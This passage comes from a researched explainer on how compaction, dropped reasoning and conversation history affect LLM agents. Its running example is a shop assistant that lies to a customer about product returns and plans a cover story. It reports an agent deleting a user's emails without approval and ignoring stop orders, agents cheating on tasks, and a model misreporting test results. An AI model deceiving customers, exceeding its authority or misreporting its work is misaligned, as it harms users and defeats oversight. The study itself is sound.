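A lie creates a similar problem. To keep up its denial, the shop's assistant has to answer the customer as if the false version were true, while the true figure is still in its system prompt. A model that confuses the two could mention the eleven returns in a later answer. But the experiment used ordinary tasks with no deception, so a model may handle its own lie better or worse than a customer's discarded suggestion.

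Some of the loss seems to come from training, and training can also reduce it. Chen and colleagues made two copies of each of four small models. One copy stayed fixed and received the complete task in a single message. They gave the other the whole conversation and trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the fixed copy. Average accuracy in conversations rose from 40.3 to 51.1 percent.

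### When a model's own replies mislead it

A full transcript also preserves the model's mistakes. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models need to see their earlier replies. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, the largest being GPT-5.2, answer the same messages with different amounts of history. Another model, GPT-5, judged which answer was better.

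Deleting the entire history made the answers much worse. But when the researchers kept all the user's messages and shortened each earlier reply to one sentence, the answers were often as good as with the full history, and sometimes better. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too. One reason is that 36 percent of the messages in these conversations did not depend on anything earlier, because people changed the subject or asked questions that stood on their own. Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to see losses as large as those in Laban and colleagues' test, where every message contains a necessary part of a single task.

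The researchers also looked for *context pollution*, in which something wrong or unsuitable in an earlier reply carries over into a later one. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then told the model to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed its earlier reply, it wrote the t-SNE code correctly. An AI judge found pollution in 14.3 percent of GPT-5.2's 729 replies and in 39.3 percent of the 150 conversations. In the most common form, the model stuck with an earlier assumption or approach despite the user's new instructions.

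To test whether the amount of text was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, in all 96 cases from the three most common categories. The pollution disappeared in every case. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause these errors. It is weaker evidence of how strongly models rely on their own words in particular, because the replacement also removed the earlier mistakes that the model could have repeated.

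In one of these trials, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. The researchers think models may give special weight to whatever appears as their own earlier replies. If so, this would help a model that has lied stay somewhat more consistent. In another conversation, a model made up a fact about a novel and repeated it in later turns. It didn't need to remember that the statement was false, and perhaps nothing in its processing marked it as false. A deliberate lie might persist in the same way, at least until a question requires the model to work out what else would have to be true if the lie were.

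Earlier replies seem to do the most harm in that kind of working out. When Huang and colleagues gave models mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues' test and removed the models' earlier replies before each new turn, accuracy partly recovered. With the replies in place, some models had carried an invented detail through several turns to a wrong final answer, and one had used its own faulty reasoning to declare the problem impossible. Products usually handle overlong histories by compaction, which shortens the record of the user's words as well as the model's.

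## What is lost when a long conversation is compacted?

Once a transcript outgrows the context window, the model can no longer read all of it at once, and many products shorten it long before that point. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, describes this compaction as a routine part of their work. Agent software often starts it early to avoid the decline in performance that comes with long contexts. In one of Anthropic's developer tools, the default threshold is 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the context window of the company's current models. OpenAI's code examples use 200,000.

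At 500 words a message, the conversation with the shop's assistant would pass 100,000 tokens at about turn 75. An agent that reads emails or files reaches that length much sooner, because every document it opens also goes into its context window.

### From threshold to summary

The simplest procedure that Anthropic documents runs in the developer's own software:

1. After each reply, the software counts the tokens used so far.
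2. If the count exceeds the threshold, the software adds a message in the user's place that asks Claude for a summary. The summary should let Claude, or another copy of it, pick up the work without the original conversation.
3. Claude writes the summary, unless the developer has given this job to a cheaper model.
4. The software deletes the message history and puts the summary in its place.
5. The conversation resumes, and Claude works from the summary as if it were the original history.

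In Anthropic's example, an agent is analysing a set of files for a report. Compaction replaces more than 50 exchanges, close to 100,000 tokens, with a single message of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The message records that the agent has analysed 52 files, that three software dependencies are out of date and that the user likes an executive summary at the top. The model no longer has the contents of the files or the wording of anything it or the user wrote.

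Anthropic's standard request for a summary covers the task and its constraints, the current state, discoveries, next steps and other context worth keeping. It specifically mentions failed approaches, the reasons for decisions and promises to the user. It doesn't mention a list of what Claude has told the user, so whether the summary preserves the false denial about the lamp depends on how Claude writes up turn 2. If the summary includes that Claude told the customer nobody had returned the lamp, Claude can stay consistent with the denial. If the summary leaves the exchange out, Claude still has the eleven returns in its system prompt but no record of denying them, and could contradict the lie by answering honestly at turn 76. A careless summary might even list "no returns" as a fact Claude had discovered about the lamp.

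The model that writes the summary must read the conversation history at its longest. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) warns that a model compressing 96,000 tokens attends to them poorly and produces short, inconsistent summaries. A long context can therefore degrade the summary as well as the model's replies.

### What each method leaves in place

Developers can shorten a conversation in several ways, which differ in what the model still has word for word.

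| Method | What takes the place of the old material | What the model still has word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the whole conversation | A readable summary | The system prompt |
| Summary of the older turns | A readable summary | The system prompt and recent turns |
| Clearing old tool results | A placeholder for each result | The messages, the tool calls and the latest results |
| Truncation | Nothing | The system prompt and recent messages |
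| OpenAI's compaction item | Encrypted data | Some items from the old window |

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a version in which the developer decides when to compact and can keep the last few turns intact. This preserves the exact wording of a lie told two turns ago, but not of one told at the start of a long conversation. Developers can also replace the standard request for a summary with their own if summaries keep dropping something that later turns need.

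Clearing tool results, unlike summarizing, leaves the model's own statements in the window, but it can remove the evidence behind them. By default, Anthropic's servers start clearing at 100,000 tokens, keep the three most recent results and replace each older one with a note. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and reports that it passed. Once that result is cleared, the model still has its false report word for word but no longer has the result that contradicts it. This is the reverse of the lamp example, where a summary could drop the lie while the truth stayed in the system prompt.

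Truncation is the crudest option. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, has a version that by default keeps 80 percent of the messages, along with the system prompt and the original input. According to *Compaction*, part of the Inspect documentation, this version discards more of the older messages each time it runs.

OpenAI's compaction method produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next request. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The server can create it while the model is still responding, so compaction may happen partway through a turn.

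OpenAI's current guide says only that the new window can also include items from the old one. According to earlier documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, all the user's messages stayed word for word, while the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and private reasoning went into the encrypted item. The shop's assistant would then have the customer's exact question about returns but no readable copy of its own denial. One developer in the thread asked a follow-up question about material inside the item and got a completely accurate answer. But this was a single informal test, and nobody outside OpenAI can open the item to see what it preserves.

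### Exact facts

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested recall of details that a summary can't paraphrase. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target. With as many as 7,000 facts in its context window, the model gave the exact value at least 99 percent of the time.

The researchers then had Claude compress 2,000 of these facts, about 111,000 characters, into a summary of about 3,000 characters. When they asked about 20 of the facts, chosen at random, the model answered 8 correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the other 12.

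Even 8 correct answers seems too many, because a summary that preserved 40 percent of the facts would contain 800 values, which at four characters each would not fit in it even without the drug names. A second test with four models gave more plausible results. Recall was 95 to 100 percent without compaction, 0 to 45 percent at fivefold compression and at most 5 percent at twentyfold. Zahn and Chana were arguing for an external database of their own design, and a list of unrelated numbers is about the hardest thing to summarise. Ordinary conversation is more repetitive, and a summary can keep its gist, much as people do.

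A false story may depend on the kind of detail this test covers. If the shop's assistant invented a sales figure in turn 10, the summary could mention the discussion of sales but omit the figure. The model might then reply that it doesn't have the figure, as Claude did here, or invent another one.

### Standing instructions

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had started deleting her email without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that handles email, calendars and other chores. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction,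 and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

Yue twice ordered the agent to stop, then ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut the machine down. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only attempted deletions and attributes the explanation to Yue.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but the public evidence for it is Yue's own diagnosis. She had tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. The loss of her original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she gave the original instruction only in the chat. OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the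 agent added the instruction to it afterwards.

The incident prompted a controlled experiment. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions. The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five versions of that message.

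Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Based on the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37 percent).

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have come from how some summaries described the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. A summary like this makes it hard to tell what the user asked for from what the model proposed.

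Wang and colleagues also added 15 different instructions to long histories and tried several ways of compacting them. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived. When they put the instruction at the start and kept only the last five turns, it almost never survived. GPT-5.4-mini preserved from 6.7 to 98 percent of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation.

The results were worst for chat histories, which the researchers had built by joining an average of 128 real conversations on related topics. A summarising model may have treated an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though the instruction began "For the rest of this session". But even when instructions occurred naturally, in software projects, no method preserved more than 28.6 percent of them.

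Compaction preserved more instructions when the history was shorter. On records of agents using tools, the best methods kept about 90 percent of instructions from histories of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer from histories of 100,000. Instructions were more likely to survive if they came near the end rather than the beginning, or if the user had labelled them important.

The most effective remedy was to keep the instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction onto the list, which the software attached to the compacted conversation. More than 90 percent of instructions then survived. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the instruction, the share of answers that followed it rose from about 54 percent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 percent. Because the small model read only the user's messages,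 this method wouldn't preserve anything the main model had claimed.

### Why task scores can hide the loss

Most of the summarising models in that experiment were small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable ones on work that takes hours. In one task, an agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. Three rules forbid it to copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. The rules appear once, in the first message, and the summarising model is explicitly asked to include lasting constraints.

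An AI judge checked which of the three rules each summary still contained. After the first compaction, an average of 0.92 rules were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Yet how often the software compacted the conversation made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent could recover most of what it needed because the goal stayed the same and its work was in files it could reopen, but it couldn't recover the rules this way. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because those agents began cheating before the first compaction.

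Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as they went along. The summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without such rules, though not correctly.

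"Don't mention the eleven returns" is this kind of rule for a model keeping up a lie. A summary could easily leave it out, because the model doesn't need it to answer the customer's next question about lamps.

### Failed attempts, reasons and false certainty

An agent also needs a record of what it has tried and how certain its findings are. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents continue without their full history. They chose 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. For each task, they stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then tried to finish the task from the summary.

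The agent succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The test was strict: the agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed from that point, so a slower but otherwise sound continuation counted as a failure. The researchers also chose the tenfold compression, and a longer summary might have preserved more.

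The effect of stopping later depended on where the agent's progress was stored.

| Point of compaction | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly saved in the code. When an agent restarted from the unfinished code at the 75 percent mark, with neither the history nor a summary, it still completed 71.9 percent of the programming tasks. In web research, the evidence existed only in the conversation, so the later the researchers stopped the run, the more evidence the summary had to preserve. A false statement to a customer also exists only in the conversation, unless the software stores it in a file or database.

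Even in programming, the code doesn't show which alternatives the agent rejected or why. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, the rate at which agents repeated finished work was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary had left out something critical. Summaries presented a tentative finding as settled in 56.7 percent of the runs in which the agent gave up or answered wrongly before using all its steps, compared with 46.0 percent of those in which it ran out of steps.

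Removing a model's earlier reasoning can also hurt its performance. When Salle and colleagues deleted the private reasoning from earlier turns before the model wrote its summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop.

A model can't easily correct a bad summary, because the text that would expose the mistake is gone. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that errors in summaries can't be detected from the compacted context alone. Some errors might still conflict with a surviving source, such as the shop's system prompt, but the model would then have to work out which was wrong.

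### Repeated compaction

A long run may go through many compactions. At the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tried, 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged between 15 and 28 per run. A detail has to survive every one of them. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that a detail still present before compaction *k* is also there afterwards. If a lost detail never returns, its chance of surviving *n* compactions is

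*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If every *p* is 0.9, the chance is 0.9ⁿ.

| Compactions | Chance that the detail survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

A detail needs about a 99.5 percent chance of surviving each compaction to have a 95 percent chance of surviving ten. Similarly, if a lie depends on ten details, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving a compaction, all ten survive one compaction only 35 percent of the time.

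Real losses don't follow this curve closely. Zahn and Chana worked 20 unusual project decisions into an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then summarised the conversation, added more work and summarised it again. On average, 91 percent of the decisions remained after the first compaction, 62 percent after the second and 46 percent after the third. If each compaction had kept 91 percent, 83 and then 75 percent would have remained. The total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so each summary had to fit more into less space. Where decisions were missing, the model went back to the usual defaults without expressing any doubt.

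The rules in Salle and colleagues' programming task disappeared more slowly than the first compaction would suggest. The first summaries kept 69 percent of them. If each compaction had kept that share of the remaining rules, less than 3 percent would have been left after ten, but the tenth summaries still contained 36 percent.

One likely reason is that some details survive compaction much more reliably than others. Suppose half of all details always survive, while the other half have a 0.8 chance of surviving each compaction. The first compaction preserves 90 percent on average, as in the simple calculation, but ten compactions preserve 55 percent instead of 35. Differences between models have a similar effect. They also make the trend in this experiment harder to interpret, because runs end at different points, so the later averages come from a different mix of models.

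Details can also come back, for example when a user repeats an instruction or the agent finds it in a file. Some of the agents in Wang and colleagues' software projects restated instructions as they worked, so a later summary could still include them.

How much is lost also depends on the software. When Inspect compacts a conversation for a second time, it detects the existing summary and summarises only what came after it. If the old summary is carried forward unchanged, the second compaction can't remove details that survived the first, but details the first one lost are still missing.

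### What the operator still has

Compaction shortens the model's input, but the full conversation can still be stored elsewhere. UK AISI explains that in Inspect, compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent's core history still contains every message. An evaluator can therefore read the full log of a run even if the model worked from a summary in the later steps.

Not every operator has such a log. Anthropic's documented procedure replaces the message history in the developer's own software, so the developer has to save a copy beforehand to keep the original. OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small.

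In the shop example, the customer may have a better record than the assistant, because the chat on the customer's screen can still show the denial from turn 2 after the model has lost it. If the customer asks at turn 80 whether the assistant said that nobody had returned the lamp, the model may answer no because its context window no longer contains that statement, but to the customer this looks like a second lie.

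An operator with the full log and a readable summary can check whether the summary omits the denial. With OpenAI's encrypted item, the operator can read what the model wrote in turn 2 but can't tell how much of it the model still has.

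## What happens to a model's private reasoning between turns?

Even if nobody compacts the conversation, its transcript lacks the private reasoning behind the false denial. Suppose that in turn 2 the shop's assistant reasoned that the eleven returns would put the customer off, and planned to blame the bulb if the customer later asked about faults. In turn 3, the customer asks what usually goes wrong with the lamp. If the model's input includes the reasoning from turn 2, the assistant can follow its plan. Otherwise it has only the denial and the eleven returns, and must work out a new answer that fits the denial.

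### From dropping reasoning to keeping it

In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lost their earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company trained the models to work without it. While a model was working on one user message, however, developers could send its reasoning back with each tool result. OpenAI found that this improved results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by about 3 percent. In 2025, Anthropic likewise required developers to return Claude's reasoning only during tool use. An agent could therefore keep its reasoning through hundreds of steps on one task, then lose it all when the user sent another message.

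Anthropic changed its default in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps all its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5*. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* confirms that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not keep all of theirs. Sonnet models began doing so with version 4.6 and Haiku models with version 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, all Claude Fable and Mythos models do too.

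OpenAI switched later, and its guide for GPT-5.5, *Reasoning models*, still describes the system as discarding reasoning between turns. GPT-5.6, released in 2026, was the first OpenAI model to use reasoning from all available turns by default, which OpenAI calls *persisted reasoning*. Its *Model guidance* recommends this when a task's goals and assumptions stay the same, and advises developers to limit the model to reasoning from the current turn when its earlier reasoning no longer applies. *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among the features of the GPT-6 models but doesn't give their default.

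Whoever runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, decides what goes back into its input. Most people use the developer's chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove reasoning from earlier turns (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026, *Computation, Not Memory*). The newer Qwen3.8-Flash can keep it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps it only in conversations that use tools (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*). Because practice varies, Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, advises developers to handle reasoning the way they did when they trained the model. Researchers have run GLM models both with and without reasoning from earlier turns, with very different results for two sizes of the same model.

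| Model | Reasoning the model receives by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Current turn |
| GPT-5.6 | All turns |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku before 5.5 | Current turn |
| Later Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models; all Fable and Mythos models | All turns |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Current turn |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All turns if the conversation uses tools, otherwise current turn |

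Even where the default is to keep reasoning from all turns, the model is stateless, so someone has to supply its earlier reasoning with each request. When a developer sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, Anthropic's servers decrypt it and Claude gets the original, but the developer can read at most a summary written by a different model. On turn 3, the assistant may therefore have more information about why it wrote the denial than the shop that runs it does.

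### How reasoning still goes missing

A conversation can move to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning. Among Claude models, reasoning mostly carries over only when the conversation moves to a higher-tier model, so Opus 5.5 can read Sonnet 5.5's reasoning but not the other way round. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 keep the reasoning of other Claude models when a conversation moves to them, but their own reasoning is lost when the conversation moves to any model outside the pair.

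The shop may not notice such a move, because some developers use software that picks a model for each message. If Fable 5.2 denies the returns in turn 2 and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 answers in turn 3, Haiku receives the lie in the transcript but not the plan to blame the bulb. Similarly, when one Claude model declines to answer and another takes over, the replacement can't read the first model's reasoning, though the first can read both models' reasoning if the conversation returns to it. Services that forward requests between different companies' models commonly remove all earlier reasoning (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*).

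A model can also lose its reasoning when the history is edited. On its newest models, Anthropic checks that everything before a piece of reasoning, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, is the same as when Claude wrote that reasoning. If the shop corrects its system prompt halfway through a conversation, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let it proceed without the affected reasoning. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic introduced the rule to protect against *distillation*, which here means training a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission. OpenAI also tells developers to preserve the history that produced the reasoning they send back.

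Changing accounts has a similar effect. Reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 is usable only by the account that produced it or a linked account. Anthropic says this is partly for privacy, because a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information in its encrypted part.

Developers sometimes remove reasoning themselves. They can set a model to use only the current turn's reasoning, clear old reasoning to save space, or not send it. Anthropic also tells developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to delete all later reasoning, because Claude may have repeated the information there.

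Compaction removes reasoning too, and sometimes more of it than the developer intended. A summary of the whole conversation replaces the old reasoning along with everything else. If the software summarises only the older turns and keeps the recent ones word for word, the recent reasoning may still fail Anthropic's check because the text before it has changed. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, warns of this in its guide to Claude Fable 5.1. If the reasoning fails the check, the model could have the exact words of a lie from two turns ago but not the reasoning behind it.

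Many of these losses are temporary, because the developer's copy still contains the reasoning. On models that check the history, the reply includes a list of what the servers left out. An operator who saves those lists can tell what earlier reasoning the model was missing at each turn, even though the operator can't read that reasoning.

### The same words with different activations

Dropping the reasoning changes how the model processes the words that remain. As a model reads, it computes *activations*, lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. If h(i, l) stands for the activations of token i after layer l, then, leaving aside information about position,

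h(i, l) = F( h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1) )

where F is the calculation that layer l performs. Before the first layer, h(i, 0) depends only on the token itself. After it, the activations also depend on the tokens that came before. When the assistant first wrote "nobody has returned it", its plan to blame the bulb was among those earlier tokens, so the plan could influence the activations for every word of the denial. The keys and values that later tokens use in attention come from these activations.

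Servers often save keys and values to avoid recomputing them on the next request, but they can reuse them only up to the first point where the new input differs from the old one. In turn 3, that point is where the reasoning used to be. The server can reuse its work on the system prompt, the question about the price, the price and the question about returns. It has to process the denial again without the plan before it, so the same words produce different activations. OpenAI said that dropping the reasoning was why o4-mini could not make full use of saved work from one turn to the next.

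If the text of the reasoning stays in the input, a server that has deleted the saved activations can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. The activations are therefore not a separate memory, and whether the model can still use its earlier reasoning depends on whether that text is in the input.

In the formula from Liu and colleagues' LiveMem paper, y ~ p_θ(y | C), the reply y depends only on the model's parameters θ and its input C. Suppose the assistant denied the returns either because it decided to deceive the customer or because it misread the system prompt and believed that nobody had returned the lamp. With the reasoning gone, C is the same in both cases at the start of turn 3, and so are the odds of every possible reply. The model may still detect that the denial conflicts with the eleven returns, because both are in its input. But it can only guess why it wrote the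 denial, just as it can only guess at a secret word that it chose in its reasoning and never wrote in a reply.

### Does keeping the reasoning help?

A model that keeps its reasoning between turns should not have to repeat work, but the measured benefit ranges from very large to slightly negative.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to use software tools correctly over several user messages. Keeping earlier reasoning improved scores by about 2 to 5 percent.

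In November 2026, Li and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare eight open-weight models. The tasks had two to eight turns, and the models always kept their reasoning within the current turn. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, pooled over three runs.

| Model | With earlier reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
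| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the two studies disagree. Li and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the effect of keeping the reasoning runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Chance may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues saw scores shift by up to about 3 percent between runs that differed only in their random choices. They also found that reformatting the same history changed scores by 6 to 8 percent, so small differences between the two teams' software could affect scores as much as keeping the reasoning did.

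Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, Baichuan-M2-32B lost 51.3 points without its earlier reasoning, while GLM-Z1-32B and Qwen3-32B barely changed. How a model behaves without that reasoning seems more informative. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, but still succeeded. On another, it needed only one extra call. Baichuan-M2-32B tended to stop before finishing. In one session it made only one call, though it had previously finished the job in four.

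Li and colleagues think that earlier reasoning mainly helps some models stay on course, and serves less as a store of facts. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-32B did about equally well whether they deleted none, half or all of its earlier reasoning. If it had needed facts from that reasoning, deleting more should have hurt its performance more. But they varied the amount deleted only for this model, which hardly needed the reasoning anyway. Baichuan's collapse may have been so complete simply because its training never included conversations with the reasoning removed.

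Deleting a model's reasoning from only some turns can be worse than deleting all of it. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from only the first 40 percent of turns, R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical tool call in 66.4 percent of sessions, compared with 22.7 percent when they deleted all of it and 16.8 percent when they kept it. In one session it listed the contents of the same folder 418 times. Changing models mid-conversation can leave a similar mixture of turns with and without reasoning.

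### Fresh reasoning and old plans

A model that reasons again before each reply may be able to replace what it lost. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by having Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B move files between two folders without touching any that were locked. From time to time, the models received a message that a file's lock had changed. The message didn't include the new state, so they had to work it out from the history.

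When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 percent, and keeping its earlier reasoning made no clear difference. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. Earlier reasoning may therefore be more useful when the model has more history to work through again.

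Private reasoning can also go out of date. The researchers set up cases in which the model had correctly noted in an earlier reply that a file was unlocked. An announcement then meant that the file was locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its old note, and in 10 when it couldn't. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. These notes were in visible replies, but private reasoning can go stale in the same way. If the customer mentions having already changed the bulb, the assistant's plan to blame the bulb could lead it to give an implausible answer.

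The evidence closest to a conversation in which the model has something to hide comes from Chen and colleagues' November 2026 tests of goal-directed dialogue. They had Qwen3.8-Flash pursue social goals, give emotional support, persuade someone to donate to charity, and haggle as a buyer, each time with a simulated partner that could not see its reasoning. They tested three versions. One dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and another kept it in an ordinary conversation. The third also kept it, but the model spoke by making tool calls and received its partner's replies as tool results.

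| Task | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept, ordinary messages | Reasoning kept, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals (score) | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation (maximum $2) | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

A margin of 0 means the buyer paid the midpoint between the two sides' target prices, and 1 means the buyer paid its own target. If the buyer wanted to pay $80 and the seller wanted $120, the margins in the table would mean prices of about $90, $89 and $85.

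In ordinary conversation, keeping the reasoning helped only with haggling. The lower score on social goals could easily be chance, since the averages varied about as much when the researchers repeated the test. The tool-call version did better on everything, even though the model had the same kind of access to its past reasoning. A plausible explanation is that developers train models extensively on long tool-using tasks, where earlier reasoning stays in view, so a model may have learned to build on it there but not in ordinary chat.

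Training could also explain why results from small open-weight models transfer poorly to the leading products. Anthropic says that keeping earlier reasoning does not harm its models' performance, and that dropping it can make them write much more, presumably because they redo the lost work. In Salle and colleagues' deletion experiment, GPT-5.4 got worse and Claude Opus 4.6 did not, which suggests that the leading models also differ from one another.

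Keeping the reasoning also takes up space in the context window. If the shop's assistant writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn and keeps all of it, the conversation reaches the 100,000-token compaction threshold at about turn 43 instead of turn 75, and the exact wording of the denial may disappear that much sooner.

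## Can a model stay true to a choice it never wrote down?

A model that has lost its private reasoning can often redo it if the transcript still contains everything it needs, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-moving task.

A *hidden choice* is something a model has chosen, such as a secret word, that the transcript does not reveal. If other words would have worked just as well, reasoning from the transcript cannot identify the one the model picked.

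### Hangman with the model as host

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a dash for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host either fills in each one or counts a miss. Suppose a model is the host and chooses "cake" in its private reasoning before its first reply. After four guesses the board is – A – E, and the player knows the word contains no S or T. "Cake" fits, but so do "game", "lane" and "wave".

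The player now guesses K. If the model still has its reasoning from the first turn, it can look up "cake" and fill in the K. If it doesn't, its input is the same as if it had chosen "game", for which K would be a miss.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration from November 2025 in which Google's Gemini 3 changed its secret word during a game. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model chose "GALAXY" and showed the player six blanks. When the player guessed A, the model reasoned that its word was "JUNGLE" and answered that there was no A. The player had no way to notice the change, because many six-letter words have no A.

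### The impossibility result

Baldelli and colleagues proved that a better model can't solve this problem if it receives only the public conversation. They call such a model a *public-only chat agent*. Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t, yₜ the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ all the messages before that turn. The agent draws its reply from a probability distribution π that depends on nothing else:

yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ )

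The agent's task is to choose a secret s privately at the start, from a set of at least two possibilities, and then to follow the rules of the game. These rules, R, determine the right reply to every message. The proof concerns two requirements:

- *Hidden-state consistency*: for one fixed secret s, every reply equals R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- *Public underdetermination*: until the game itself has narrowed the possibilities down to one, at least one other secret still fits the transcript. An agent that simply announces its word fails this requirement.

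In the Hangman example, the proof goes as follows:

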